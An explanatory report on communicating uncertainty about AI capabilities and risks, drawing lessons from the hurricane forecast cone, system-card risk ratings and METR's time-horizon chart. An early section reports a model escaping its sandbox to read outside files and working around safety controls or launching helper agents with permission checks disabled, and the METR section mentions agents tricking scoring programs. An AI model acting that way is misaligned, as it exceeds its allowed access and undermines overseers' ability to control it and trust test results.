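# Communicating uncertainty about AI capabilities and risks with lessons from weather forecasting

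## What is uncertain in claims about AI, and why compare them with weather forecasts

Uncertainty communication means telling an audience how confident an expert is in a claim and how far off the claim could be. Weather services have done this for decades with rain percentages, storm maps and warnings, and researchers have measured how people interpret and act on them. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), organisations that test it and governments that oversee it now make similar statements about what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. Most people who hear these statements cannot check them, but some still have to act on them.

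For example, on 1 September 2026 the US AI developer Anthropic rated "the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low" in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report of test results, with each major model. The rating concerns alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against the intentions of the people who build or use it. Anthropic attributed the change to its "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

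A reader can see from this which way the assessment moved and why, but not how large the risk is. The summary gives no number for either phrase, so "low" could mean one chance in twenty or one in ten thousand. It also gives no time period, and a reader cannot tell whether the rating covers this model alone or everything the company runs. The two phrases are also easy to confuse. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the summary first listed alignment risk as "low" where the detailed section had "very low", and the company corrected the error on 25 June. Someone who read only the summary could not have spotted the error, whereas in September the same one-word difference was a real change of assessment.

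### Four kinds of claim

Anthropic's rating is a judgement of risk. Other claims about AI include measurements of capability, forecasts of future capability and incident reports. What is uncertain depends on the kind of claim.

A measured capability is a test result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built this test, described in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task on its own with software tools, gets the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The score is the share of projects that pass. Although the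 agent's results on these projects are known, it is uncertain how well it would do on others.

Forecasts of AI capabilities would be uncertain even if we could measure today's models perfectly, because the pace of progress may change. The best score on the index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, and anyone who extends that trend to 2028 is assuming that the pace will last. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a time-horizon chart that plots the length of task agents can complete, and anyone who extends it makes the same assumption.

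Experts judge risk by weighing test results, past events and theory to estimate a harm that may never have happened. The evidence varies by risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers, there is now robust empirical evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that may come with future capabilities, experts rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

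An incident report describes something that has already occurred. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was running in, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The event is certain, but how often such events happen is not. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes that harms such as fraud and blackmail are visible, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. The paper treats media counts of AI incidents as an early-warning signal and an incomplete measure of harm.

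Developers sometimes know how many responses they checked, so they can report how often they found a problem. Anthropic's monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, or launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses (0.01%). That rate could still mean nearly 1,000 cases in ten million responses, so readers also need the total number of monitored responses to judge how many cases there could have been.

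### Probability, reference class, confidence interval and calibration

A probability expresses how strongly to expect an event, but listeners easily confuse it with how bad the event would be. In *Communicating Uncertainty* (2012), the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff describes a survey from the bird flu scare of 2005 that asked how likely the H5N1 virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most public health experts put the chance at around 10%. Technology experts at the same meeting gave higher figures, and Fischhoff's best guess is that they noticed the health experts' alarm and inferred a high probability from it. But the respondents expected about 15% of those infected to die, and at that fatality rate a 10% chance is reason enough for alarm. An official who means 10% but whom the public takes to mean 70% will look like an alarmist if no pandemic comes.

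The reference class is the set of cases that a probability refers to. Fischhoff points out that people have a feeling for what 70% means in a rain forecast but often do not know what it is 70% of. Some think it is the share of the day with rain, and others think it is the share of the area. In the United States, it is the chance of measurable rain at the weather station, meaning that such rain falls on seven in ten days like the one forecast.

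The Remote Labor Index covers a narrower reference class than "remote work". Its projects come from 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork, and Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. They warn that an AI with a perfect score could still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI later gave Fable 5.2 and five other models real tasks from its own work, and that none met the group's standard for an employee. This is compatible with a score of 41.3% on the index, since both the tasks and the standard are different.

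A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how much the estimate could change with a different sample of data. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 230 of their projects for scoring. For a score of 41.3% on those projects, the usual 95% formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.413 × 0.587 / 230), or about 6.4 percentage points, and an interval of roughly 35% to 48%. The margin matters most when two scores are close. In the original results, the leading agent scored 2.5% and the next two scored 2.1%, a difference of about one project, but the results tables have no intervals to show how uncertain that lead is.

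An interval of this sort accounts only for chance in which projects were in the test. In July 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 16.1%. The score came from the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the company Scale AI. US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. If the model had failed the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The testers also allowed it up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for its rivals, because it costs more to use. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove the difference in budgets.

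Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, rain should fall on about 30 of them. The count would usually land between 21 and 39 by chance, so 34 wet days would be consistent with good calibration, while 60 would show that the probabilities were much too low. With only ten such forecasts, anything from one wet day to six would be unremarkable. Establishing calibration therefore takes a long record, and a single event can hardly test it. As Fischhoff notes, one outcome refutes a probability only if the forecaster said 0% or 100%.

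A forecaster can be well calibrated and still of little use. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 60% on half the days and 0% on the other half, and it rains on 60% of the first group and none of the second. Statisticians compare the two with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1, no rain counts as 0, and a lower score is better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.12, because the second can separate days when rain is likely from days when it is not. Fischhoff calls this ability resolution.

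### Chance in the world and gaps in knowledge

The same percentage can describe two kinds of uncertainty. Before a fair coin is tossed, heads has a 50% chance, and no amount of study will improve on that estimate. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the result is fixed, and 50% describes only the ignorance of people who have not looked. Statisticians call the first kind aleatory and the second epistemic.

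Weather services have run into trouble by using one label for two kinds of uncertainty. The US Climate Prediction Center publishes seasonal maps of whether temperature and rainfall will probably be above, near or below normal. *Completing the Forecast* (2006), a National Research Council review of how US forecasters convey uncertainty, criticises the label "Equal Chances" on these maps. Forecasters put it on areas where none of their tools has shown any skill, but readers may think the forecasters studied the area and found the three outcomes equally likely. A farmer might reasonably plan around those equal odds without realising that the forecasters have no useful forecast for the area.

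Much of what experts say about AI is uncertain in the same way as a coin that has landed but is still covered. Better access to information can reduce this kind of uncertainty, though it wouldn't help anyone predict tomorrow's coin toss. For example, after testing Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR (2026) was "uncertain" whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it "unlikely." The model either has that ability or lacks it. METR based its observations on access to the model and some information from Anthropic, and it refers readers to a later assessment for which it had much more of the company's internal information.

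Gaps in knowledge can also justify a higher risk rating when nothing in the world has become more dangerous. In an invented example, an assessor is sure that a risk is one in 10,000, then comes to think there is a one-in-ten chance that it is really one in 100. The average is now 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about one in 900, which is roughly eleven times the original estimate, only because the assessor has become less confident. Anthropic's reference to increased uncertainty when it moved its rating from "very low" to "low" fits this pattern, but without numbers nobody outside the company can tell how far its estimate moved.

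### What publics and policymakers have to decide

Members of the public decide whether to rely on an AI tool at work, whether to let a child use one, and whether to train for a trade that AI may take over. They also vote. For most of these choices, they need the gist of a claim about AI and some idea of how much to trust it.

Policymakers decide for other people, often with incomplete evidence. They may have to choose whether to require tests, restrict a release or pay for emergency preparations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses what an earlier international scientific report called the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early do so without a large body of evidence, but if they wait and capabilities advance suddenly, society may be unprepared or mitigation may no longer be possible. It matters a great deal to policymakers whether more research would settle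 the question soon, because that determines how much they could gain by waiting.

Fischhoff observes that when a message is vague, elite decision-makers may be able to demand clarity from the experts who serve them. Ordinary readers have only what was published, and they can be blamed for misunderstanding it even when it was unclear.

### Why weather

Weather forecasters make predictions every day and learn the outcomes within hours or days. Few other experts get as much practice and feedback, and this has helped forecasters estimate the chance of rain accurately. Fischhoff cites Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler's finding that when forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. He contrasts this with the work of Philip Tetlock, who collected predictions from foreign policy experts for years and concluded that they were generally overconfident. Researchers have also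 studied the audience for weather forecasts for decades, in surveys, in experiments and after disasters.

The failures in that record are as useful as the successes. Months before the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, in 1997, the National Weather Service issued an outlook that gave two river levels but no error range. The National Research Council recounts that townspeople interpreted the two numbers in different ways and generally did not realise that the water could rise much higher. It rose several feet higher, and many blamed the service for a bad forecast. Yet a later analysis found that the flood crest was within the expected error for such a forecast. The forecasters had known their prediction was uncertain, and the city engineer said afterwards that with proper notice the city could have protected itself to almost any height.

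AI differs from weather, so a finding about rain or river forecasts needs testing before anyone applies it to a system card. Each of the cases that follow uses five questions to do this.

1. Do readers make the same mistake? Weather researchers have traced particular misreadings, such as taking the edge of the hurricane forecast cone for the edge of the danger, and have tried out remedies. A remedy carries over only if readers of AI claims go wrong in the same way.

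2. Is the uncertainty of the same kind? A rain percentage has a long record of similar days behind it. If an AI claim is uncertain mainly because experts lack knowledge, a format that suits rain may make the claim look firmer than it is.

3. Does anyone check the forecasts soon enough for the source to earn trust? Participants at a workshop, in the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003), held that past hits and misses help determine the credibility of later forecasts, and they wanted users to have a "measuring stick". A prediction about AI in 2035 offers nothing to measure for years.

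4. Is there an action the reader can take? Research on risk communication, as the National Research Council summarises it, suggests that people act on clear, consistent warnings that recommend a specific response. A tornado warning comes with advice to take shelter, and even there false alarms complicate matters; many warnings about AI come with no advice at all.

5. Does the source gain from being believed? The workshop participants worried that competition could push weather forecasters towards hype. AI developers assess products that they also sell, and outside testers may depend on them for access: METR worked on Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

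## The hurricane forecast cone

The forecast cone, widely known as the "cone of uncertainty", is a map that the US National Hurricane Center publishes to show where the centre of a tropical storm or hurricane will probably travel over the next five days. It starts at the storm's current position and widens with time, because forecasters make larger errors the further ahead they look. In the five days in 2017 when Hurricane Irma was approaching Miami, the cone map accounted for more than 70% of page views on the Center's website, as Henson (2026) reports in *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season*. Broadcasters and weather apps base their own graphics on it. Researchers have surveyed the public about the cone and tested it against alternatives, which makes it one of the best-studied uncertainty bands in public use.

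### How forecasters build the cone

Before 2002 the Center's maps showed the official forecast as a single line. Experts urged people not to "focus on the skinny line", since a storm can easily leave its forecast track and does damage far from its centre. In 2002 the Center introduced the cone, which showed readers that the storm might go to either side.

In its update for the 2026 season, the National Hurricane Center (2026) explains how it draws the forecast cone. An official forecast gives the expected position of the storm's centre at fixed times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. For each of these times, the Center measures how far its forecasts over the previous five years were from the storms' actual positions. It then draws a circle around the forecast position, just large enough to contain two-thirds of those errors. The cone is the outline of the area the circles sweep out along the track,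 and the published map leaves out the circles. The earliest cones used circles with radii equal to the average error over ten years. The Center has used the two-thirds rule since 2007.

For 2026 the circles have these radii:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic (nautical miles) | Atlantic (km) | Eastern and central North Pacific (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 46 | 25 |
| 24 | 39 | 72 | 37 |
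| 48 | 62 | 115 | 56 |
| 72 | 95 | 176 | 78 |
| 96 | 134 | 248 | 106 |
| 120 | 200 | 370 | 138 |

In two-thirds of the Atlantic forecasts from 2021 to 2025, the storm's centre was within 39 nautical miles of the position forecasters had predicted a day earlier, and within 200 nautical miles of the position they had predicted five days earlier. If forecasters do about as well in 2026, one centre in three will be outside its circle at any given forecast time, so a centre outside its circle does not mean the forecast was wrong.

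The two-thirds probability applies to each circle separately, at one particular hour. Suppose a storm follows its forecast line exactly but travels at 12 knots and runs 12 hours late. Three days into the forecast it is 144 nautical miles behind schedule, well outside its 95-mile circle, but still inside the cone because the circles for earlier hours cover that stretch of the track. An expert who spoke to WUSF (2023), a Florida public radio station, described the cone as a two-out-of-three chance that the centre will be somewhere inside it, which is a fair summary for a radio audience. But the two-thirds is not the chance that the storm will hit any particular town. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) make this mistake in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, where they describe places inside the boundary as having a 66% likelihood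 of being struck by the centre. Two towns on opposite sides of the five-day circle can be almost 400 nautical miles apart, so the centre cannot have a two-thirds chance of being over each of them at the same hour.

The Center also uses the same radii for every storm in an ocean basin all season. The circles stay the same size whether the computer models agree or disagree about where a particular storm will turn. The radii are based on the last five years of official forecasts, so the width of the cone reflects how accurate forecasters have been on average, not how confident they are about the storm on the map.

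Finally, the cone covers only the path of the storm's centre. Wind, rain and storm surge (seawater that a storm pushes ashore) can reach far beyond it, and a large storm and a small one on the same forecast track get the same cone. The cone also shrinks as forecasts improve, even though storms have not become smaller. Most of the Atlantic radii for 2026 are 4% to 8% smaller than in 2025, and the five-day radius fell from 213 nautical miles to 200. A town that was just inside the cone in 2025 could therefore be outside it in 2026 with the same forecast track and the same danger from wind and water.

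### Hurricanes Charley and Ian

In August 2004 the official forecast track for Hurricane Charley ran towards Tampa Bay, on Florida's west coast. Charley turned earlier than forecast and came ashore well to the south, near Punta Gorda, as a Category 4 hurricane, the second-highest category. Punta Gorda was inside the cone and under a hurricane warning, but many people had been watching the forecast track to Tampa. *Misinterpretations of the "cone of uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 hurricane season* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) documents how residents misread the cone that year.

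Hurricane Ian followed a similar course in September 2022. Less than 36 hours before landfall, the forecast line still showed it striking near Tampa Bay. Ian instead moved towards the right-hand edge of the cone and hit near Fort Myers, also as a Category 4. The storm was so large that its surge caused major flooding as far south as Naples, well outside the cone. Henson reports at least 161 deaths and $112 billion in damage. Confusion and criticism over the cone followed, and the Miami Herald (2022) concluded that the single graphic "isn't great at explaining what's coming."

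People could misread the cone in two ways during these storms. Punta Gorda was inside the cone for Charley, but a resident who watched only the central line would have underestimated the risk. Someone in Naples who trusted the cone's edge would have underestimated the risk from Ian. This second error is the containment reading, in which people take the edge of an uncertainty band for the line between danger and safety. The Center had already tried the simplest remedy, a banner on Ian's cone map stating that hazardous conditions can occur outside the cone.

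The death toll cannot show how many people made either mistake, because people stay in a hurricane's path for many reasons, including lacking money or transport and having come through earlier storms unharmed. Researchers had to ask people how they read the cone to find out how common the mistakes are.

### What Floridians think the cone shows

In the largest of these studies, *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty" Graphic*, Evans, Broad and colleagues (2022) first held eight focus groups, in English and Spanish, in which 54 Miami residents struggled with the amount of information on the map. They then surveyed 2,847 adults who had lived in Florida for at least 18 months, recruiting them in 2019 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Respondents saw a real cone map without the storm's name or date and judged whether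 statements about it were true or false.

Many got the basic points wrong:

- 48% thought the cone shows that areas outside it are not predicted to be damaged.
- 48% thought it shows all possible paths of the storm's centre.
- 44% thought they could find the size of the storm on the map.
- 40% thought they could identify the areas where damage will occur.

Only 18% answered all four questions about the cone correctly. The same percentage answered all five questions about the whole map correctly, although 80% got at least three of those five right.

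Someone guessing at random would get all four true-or-false questions right about 6% of the time, so the respondents as a group did better than chance. But a guesser would also get any single question wrong half the time, which is very close to the 48% who were wrong about the cone's edge. That 48% probably includes both people who firmly believe the edge limits the damage and people who guessed. Neither group knew what the edge meant, but a firm false belief is more dangerous than a guess because it gives people a reason to stay put.

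On the survey's map, the last part of the cone was dotted. The dots only marked the later days of the forecast, but 58% of respondents thought they showed the storm at its largest size. Guessing is a less likely explanation for this result. Some other answers were very odd. When respondents ranked the map's colours by how much they would worry, 29% were least worried about a hurricane warning. More people were most worried by "D", the letter for a tropical depression, than by "M" for a major hurricane. The legend or the ranking scale may have confused these respondents, or they may have been clicking through quickly.

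The sample was also younger, more educated and less Hispanic than Florida's population. About 60% of respondents were under 35 and only 8% were over 55, whereas 21% of Floridians are over 65. About 54% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 30% statewide, and 16% were Hispanic or Latino, compared with 26%. It is hard to tell whether these differences raised or lowered the scores. Older and richer respondents gave more correct answers, so a sample with more older people might have scored better. More educated respondents did worse on some questions, which surprised Evans and colleagues. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to how common each misreading is. They do not measure what people do when a storm is coming, because the true-or-false questions tested only comprehension.

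Gina Eosco, who directs a programme office at the US weather agency and has long studied how people interpret the cone, considers the exact definition less important. She told Henson that the public treats the cone as an area of concern and a reason to keep watching the forecast. If so, residents inside the cone can misunderstand the two-thirds rule and still respond sensibly. But residents just outside it may decide that they have nothing to watch for.

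### Does the central line make things worse?

After Charley, an obvious idea was to remove the line from the map. The Center publishes the cone both with and without the line, but the evidence on which version is better is mixed.

*Risk Perception and Hurricane Preparedness* (Collins, 2013) reports a preliminary experiment at the University of Central Florida in which participants saw a track line that crossed their area, a track line that missed it, or no line. Participants who saw the line miss their area were less proactive about preparing than the other two groups. Those who saw it cross their area were no more proactive than those who saw no line. Collins concluded from this that "less is more", and called for more representative samples and tests with real hurricane graphics.

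In *Dynamic Simulation of Hurricane Risk Response* (2013), Robert Meyer and colleagues report a different result from a web simulation. Florida residents followed an approaching hurricane, looked up news and forecasts as they wished, and indicated how they would prepare. People whose maps included the track line prepared more than people who saw only the cone, even if they lived far from the line. The simulation was closer to a real storm than a single picture is, because participants could follow the threat as it developed. The line may make the storm seem more definite, and this may outweigh the reassurance it gives people who live far from it. Neither study tested this explanation, and together they give the Center no clear reason to drop the line.

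### Experiments with other displays

Some readers think a wider cone means a bigger storm, and removing the line would not address that belief. To study it, researchers at the University of Utah and elsewhere have compared the cone with an ensemble display, often called a spaghetti plot, which draws many possible tracks as separate lines. The tracks start together and spread out, which shows the uncertainty growing without putting a boundary around it.

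In 2016, Ruginski and colleagues compared five hurricane forecast displays in an experiment that Padilla and colleagues summarise. Three displays were cones, including the standard one with a central line, one without the line, and one with colour that became stronger where the storm was more likely to go. The other two were a central line alone and an ensemble of possible tracks. Participants saw an oil platform on the map and rated how much damage it would suffer, from 1 (none) to 7 (severe). With all three cones, people expected more damage to a platform in the middle of the track if the storm would reach it later, whereas with the ensemble they expected less. People who saw a cone were also more likely to report that the map showed the hurricane growing. Removing the line or adding colour did not correct this misreading, which suggests that the widening outline caused it.

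"Damage" could mean that people expected a larger storm, a stronger one, or both. Padilla and colleagues tested size and strength separately. Each of 179 Utah students used either a cone or an ensemble to judge either a hurricane's size or its wind speed. The researchers told them to assume that the storm would hit the oil rig marked on the map. The students knew the storm's starting size or strength and chose its later value on a nine-step scale. Neither map gave any information about changes in size or strength, so the correct answer was always "no change".

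At the centre of the track, students who saw the cone raised their size estimates by 0.69 of a step more than students who saw the ensemble, and their wind estimates by 0.85 of a step more. Afterwards, 70% of the cone group mistakenly agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger over time, compared with 39% of the ensemble group.

The ensemble also encouraged another misreading. Students who saw it expected weaker winds the further the rig was from the middle of the tracks, and this effect was about twice as strong as with the cone. Padilla and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how the tracks spread. But the students were supposed to assume that the storm had reached the rig. A storm is less likely to go where the tracks thin out, but it would be no weaker if it did. The students seem to have mistaken a lower probability for a milder event. Fischhoff suspected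 the reverse in his bird flu survey, where technology experts may have judged an event likely because it would be severe.

The ensemble has a more serious drawback, which is that it can mislead people looking for their own town when a track runs through it. In a second experiment, 43 students saw two oil rigs about 100 kilometres apart and chose the one that would receive more damage. The better choice was always the rig closer to the middle of the forecast. In each trial, a track ran through one of the two rigs. Students chose the farther rig in 304 of 688 trials (44%) when the track ran through it, but in only 12 of 688 when the track ran through the closer one. A third experiment, with 35 students, added the option "equal damage" and confirmed the result. Among the trials in which students picked a rig, they picked the farther one in 238 of 420 when a track crossed it, and in 1 of 481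 when no track did.

The tracks in an ensemble are only a sample of the routes a storm might take. In a different sample, a line that crosses one town might cross the next town instead. Residents may therefore worry too much if a line crosses their town, or too little if their town falls between two lines. Padilla and colleagues recommend ensembles for judging patterns or whole regions rather than single points, although most people consult a hurricane map to learn about a single point.

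The participants in these experiments were students, only 3% of whom had been through a hurricane, and none had a house or family at risk. The results are good evidence about how people interpret a shape, but weaker evidence about what Gulf Coast residents would do. Padilla and colleagues also suggest that readers confuse width with size because distance on a map stands for real distance, so they take a wide shape for a wide object. The researchers expect summary bands to work best where nobody could mistake the boundary for a physical one, and they leave open how people read other kinds of chart.

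Witt and Clegg, psychologists at Colorado State University, tried to keep the advantages of an ensemble without its lines. Their display, which Manning (2021) describes in *Psychology researchers offer better tool for visualizing hurricane danger*, uses moving dots they call "zoomies". Each dot follows one possible path across the map, leaving no permanent line through anyone's town. In simulated evacuation decisions, Witt and Clegg found that people who used the cone were much less willing to evacuate from places just outside its edge than from places just inside. With the moving dots, willingness declined more gradually with distance. This is the most direct evidence here that the containment reading affects decisions as well as quiz answers. However, the display needs a screen and a viewer who watches for a few seconds, and a newspaper or a screenshot on social media can't show the movement.

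Keeping the cone and explaining it might be simpler. Padilla and colleagues acknowledge that the Utah students, who had received little explanation, might have made fewer mistakes with more. *Explicit versus actionable knowledge* (Boone, Gunalp and Hegarty, 2018) examined the effect of explaining the conventions behind hurricane graphics. Its title refers to the difference between being able to state a rule and being able to use it. A person can learn that the cone does not show the size of the storm, repeat this correctly in a test, and still rely on the cone's shape when judging the danger to a particular place. Public agencies also can't ensure that everyone gets the explanation, because many people see the cone in a broadcast or shared image that leaves it out.

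Another option is to show residents the risk for specific places. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University polled more than a thousand Floridians, along with forecasters, broadcasters and emergency managers. One of their best-performing graphics kept the cone and added a short chart showing the percentage chance of landfall and the range of possible storm intensities for a few named places. Readers do not have to infer local risk from the shape of the cone, and the chart can show that a place outside it still has some chance of landfall.

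### The 2026 redesign

The Center changed its standard cone in May 2026. Earlier versions showed hurricane and tropical storm warnings only along the coast, although some recent storms did their worst damage inland. Hurricane Helene in 2024 killed more than 100 people in and around western North Carolina, mostly through flooding. The new map colours all land under a watch or warning. A watch means that dangerous conditions are possible, and a warning means that forecasters expect them. The new map also uses one shade for the whole five-day cone, replacing the dotted section that 58% of survey respondents had misread.

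The coloured areas mark places in danger both inside and outside the cone, so they address the mistaken idea that danger stays inside it more directly than any change to the cone's outline could. Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* reports mixed results from a test of the design, in which the university's researchers showed residents of Florida and Georgia either the old map or the new one. People who saw the new map were better at identifying the areas under a watch, but no better at identifying the areas under a warning, which matters more. They also did not see the storm as riskier or express stronger intentions to protect themselves.

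Perceived risk and intentions may not have changed because the map doesn't persuade anyone, or because the study was too small to detect a modest effect. The university's announcement does not give the number of participants. An average over all readers could also hide changes, because a better map would ideally raise concern where the danger is high and lower it in places with no watch or warning. Still, the results don't support the hope that people who can find the right information on a map will act on it.

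The Center tested an experimental cone alongside the standard one throughout the 2026 season. The first of its two changes is to replace the circle around each forecast position with an ellipse, which can be longer in the direction of travel than across it. A circle allows for the same error in every direction, but errors from a storm moving faster or slower than expected tend to be larger than errors to the left or right of the track, especially on the fourth and fifth days.

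The second change raises the share of storms that the cone is supposed to contain from two-thirds to 90%. With circles, each radius would have to grow by about 45% if errors followed a bell curve and were equally large in all directions. The five-day Atlantic radius would go from 200 nautical miles to about 290. Many more people would be inside a cone every year, often without any damage following, and they might start to ignore it. Because the ellipses take up less room at the sides, the Center can aim for 90% mainly by making the cone longer. Robbie Berg, the Center's warning coordination meteorologist, told Henson that the change "doesn't increase the width of the cone much."

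The Center expects storm centres to fall inside each ellipse 90% of the time, and it bases the two axes on the 90th percentiles of its speed errors and its sideways errors. If it uses those percentiles directly, the true share must be below 90%, because a storm has to be close enough to the forecast in both directions at once. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the ellipse would contain only about 74% of storm centres. The Center may already adjust for this, and its forecasters can check the 90% figure by counting how often past storms ended up inside.

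Berg said that "it was taking people by surprise when the hurricane would move outside the cone". A wider cone should make this less common if the storm's centre leaves its ellipse one time in ten, instead of leaving its circle one time in three. People who believe that the cone shows all possible paths would be wrong less often, but they might also become more confident in that false belief and less prepared when a storm does leave the cone.

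Widening the band does not correct the other misreadings. The experimental cone still shows only the likely path of the storm's centre, so surge and wind can reach far beyond its edge, as they did in Ian. People just outside the cone may still think they are safe. Readers who mistake the size of the cone for the size of the storm may think the storm is even larger. Residents still cannot use the cone to work out the chance that the storm will reach a particular town.

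The 2026 Atlantic season provided little evidence for judging the new cone. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic had ten named storms, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. The Center offered the experimental cone beside the standard one as Isaias approached the US Gulf coast in October. Successive forecasts for the same storm tend to miss in the same direction, so ten storms provide far fewer independent tests than the number of forecasts would suggest. The eastern Pacific was busier, and the Center may learn more there about whether the ellipses contain the right share of storms.

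*Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics* (Rhome, 2026) invited public comments until 30 November, and the Center does not appear to have released any results by early December. The Center can learn from the comments whether people who chose to fill in an online form like the new cone. To learn whether fewer readers treat its edge as the limit of the danger, researchers would have to show the old and new cones to different groups and compare what people just outside each edge decide to do.

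## METR's chart of AI time horizons

METR's chart plots AI models by release date and time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete with a success rate of about 50%. The length of a task is the time a human expert takes to do it. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) and found that the leading models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

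The chart soon reached people far outside AI research. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the New York Times compared it with Moore's law, the repeated doubling over decades of the number of transistors on a chip. They also say the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development from people including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. Fox writes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

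### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts by measuring how long people take to complete tasks. Its suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take less than 30 hours. Each has full instructions and a program that marks the answer pass or fail. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hires are professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

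METR could not get usable human completion times for 29% of the tasks, so it uses an expert's estimate for those. An online review, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, adds that METR paid people extra for speed or success and counted anyone still working after eight hours as having failed. The eight-hour limit is probably one reason METR has so few measured times for its longest tasks.

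Next, an AI agent attempts each task, typically six or eight times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% success for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. For a task that takes a human time *t*, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

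where *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is simply *h*. At 80% the bracket is 1/4.

For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's figures in August 2025 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, recorded at the time. In minutes, 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), which makes β about 0.81. With *h* and β known, the first formula gives the rest of the curve:

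| Time the task takes a human expert | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, and the horizon is one point on that curve. GPT-5 fails one in three of the hour-long tasks, which are much shorter than its horizon, and passes about one in four of the tasks that take a person a full working day.

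The same formula gives a 99% horizon of 29 seconds, but that figure depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on data. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

A 50% success rate can also mean either that the model always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, or that it passes each task half the time. METR places the truth somewhere in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the 26 models that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% if every attempt were an independent draw from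 the fitted curve. If an agent fails at a task with a 50% success rate, a second try is therefore less than 50% likely to work.

### What the interval covers

METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To calculate the interval, METR repeatedly draws a random set of task families (groups of similar tasks) from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks. It refits the curve to each sample, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizon estimates form the interval. Kwa wrote that METR means its error bars to be taken seriously, and that he had no idea whether the model's "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

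The top of this interval is 11 times the bottom. METR later estimated that horizons since 2023 had doubled about every 131 days, and at that pace the leading horizon takes about 15 months to grow by a factor of 11. A reader who saw only the dot would place the model about nine months too far back on the trend if its true horizon were at the top of the interval, and about six months too far ahead if it were at the bottom.

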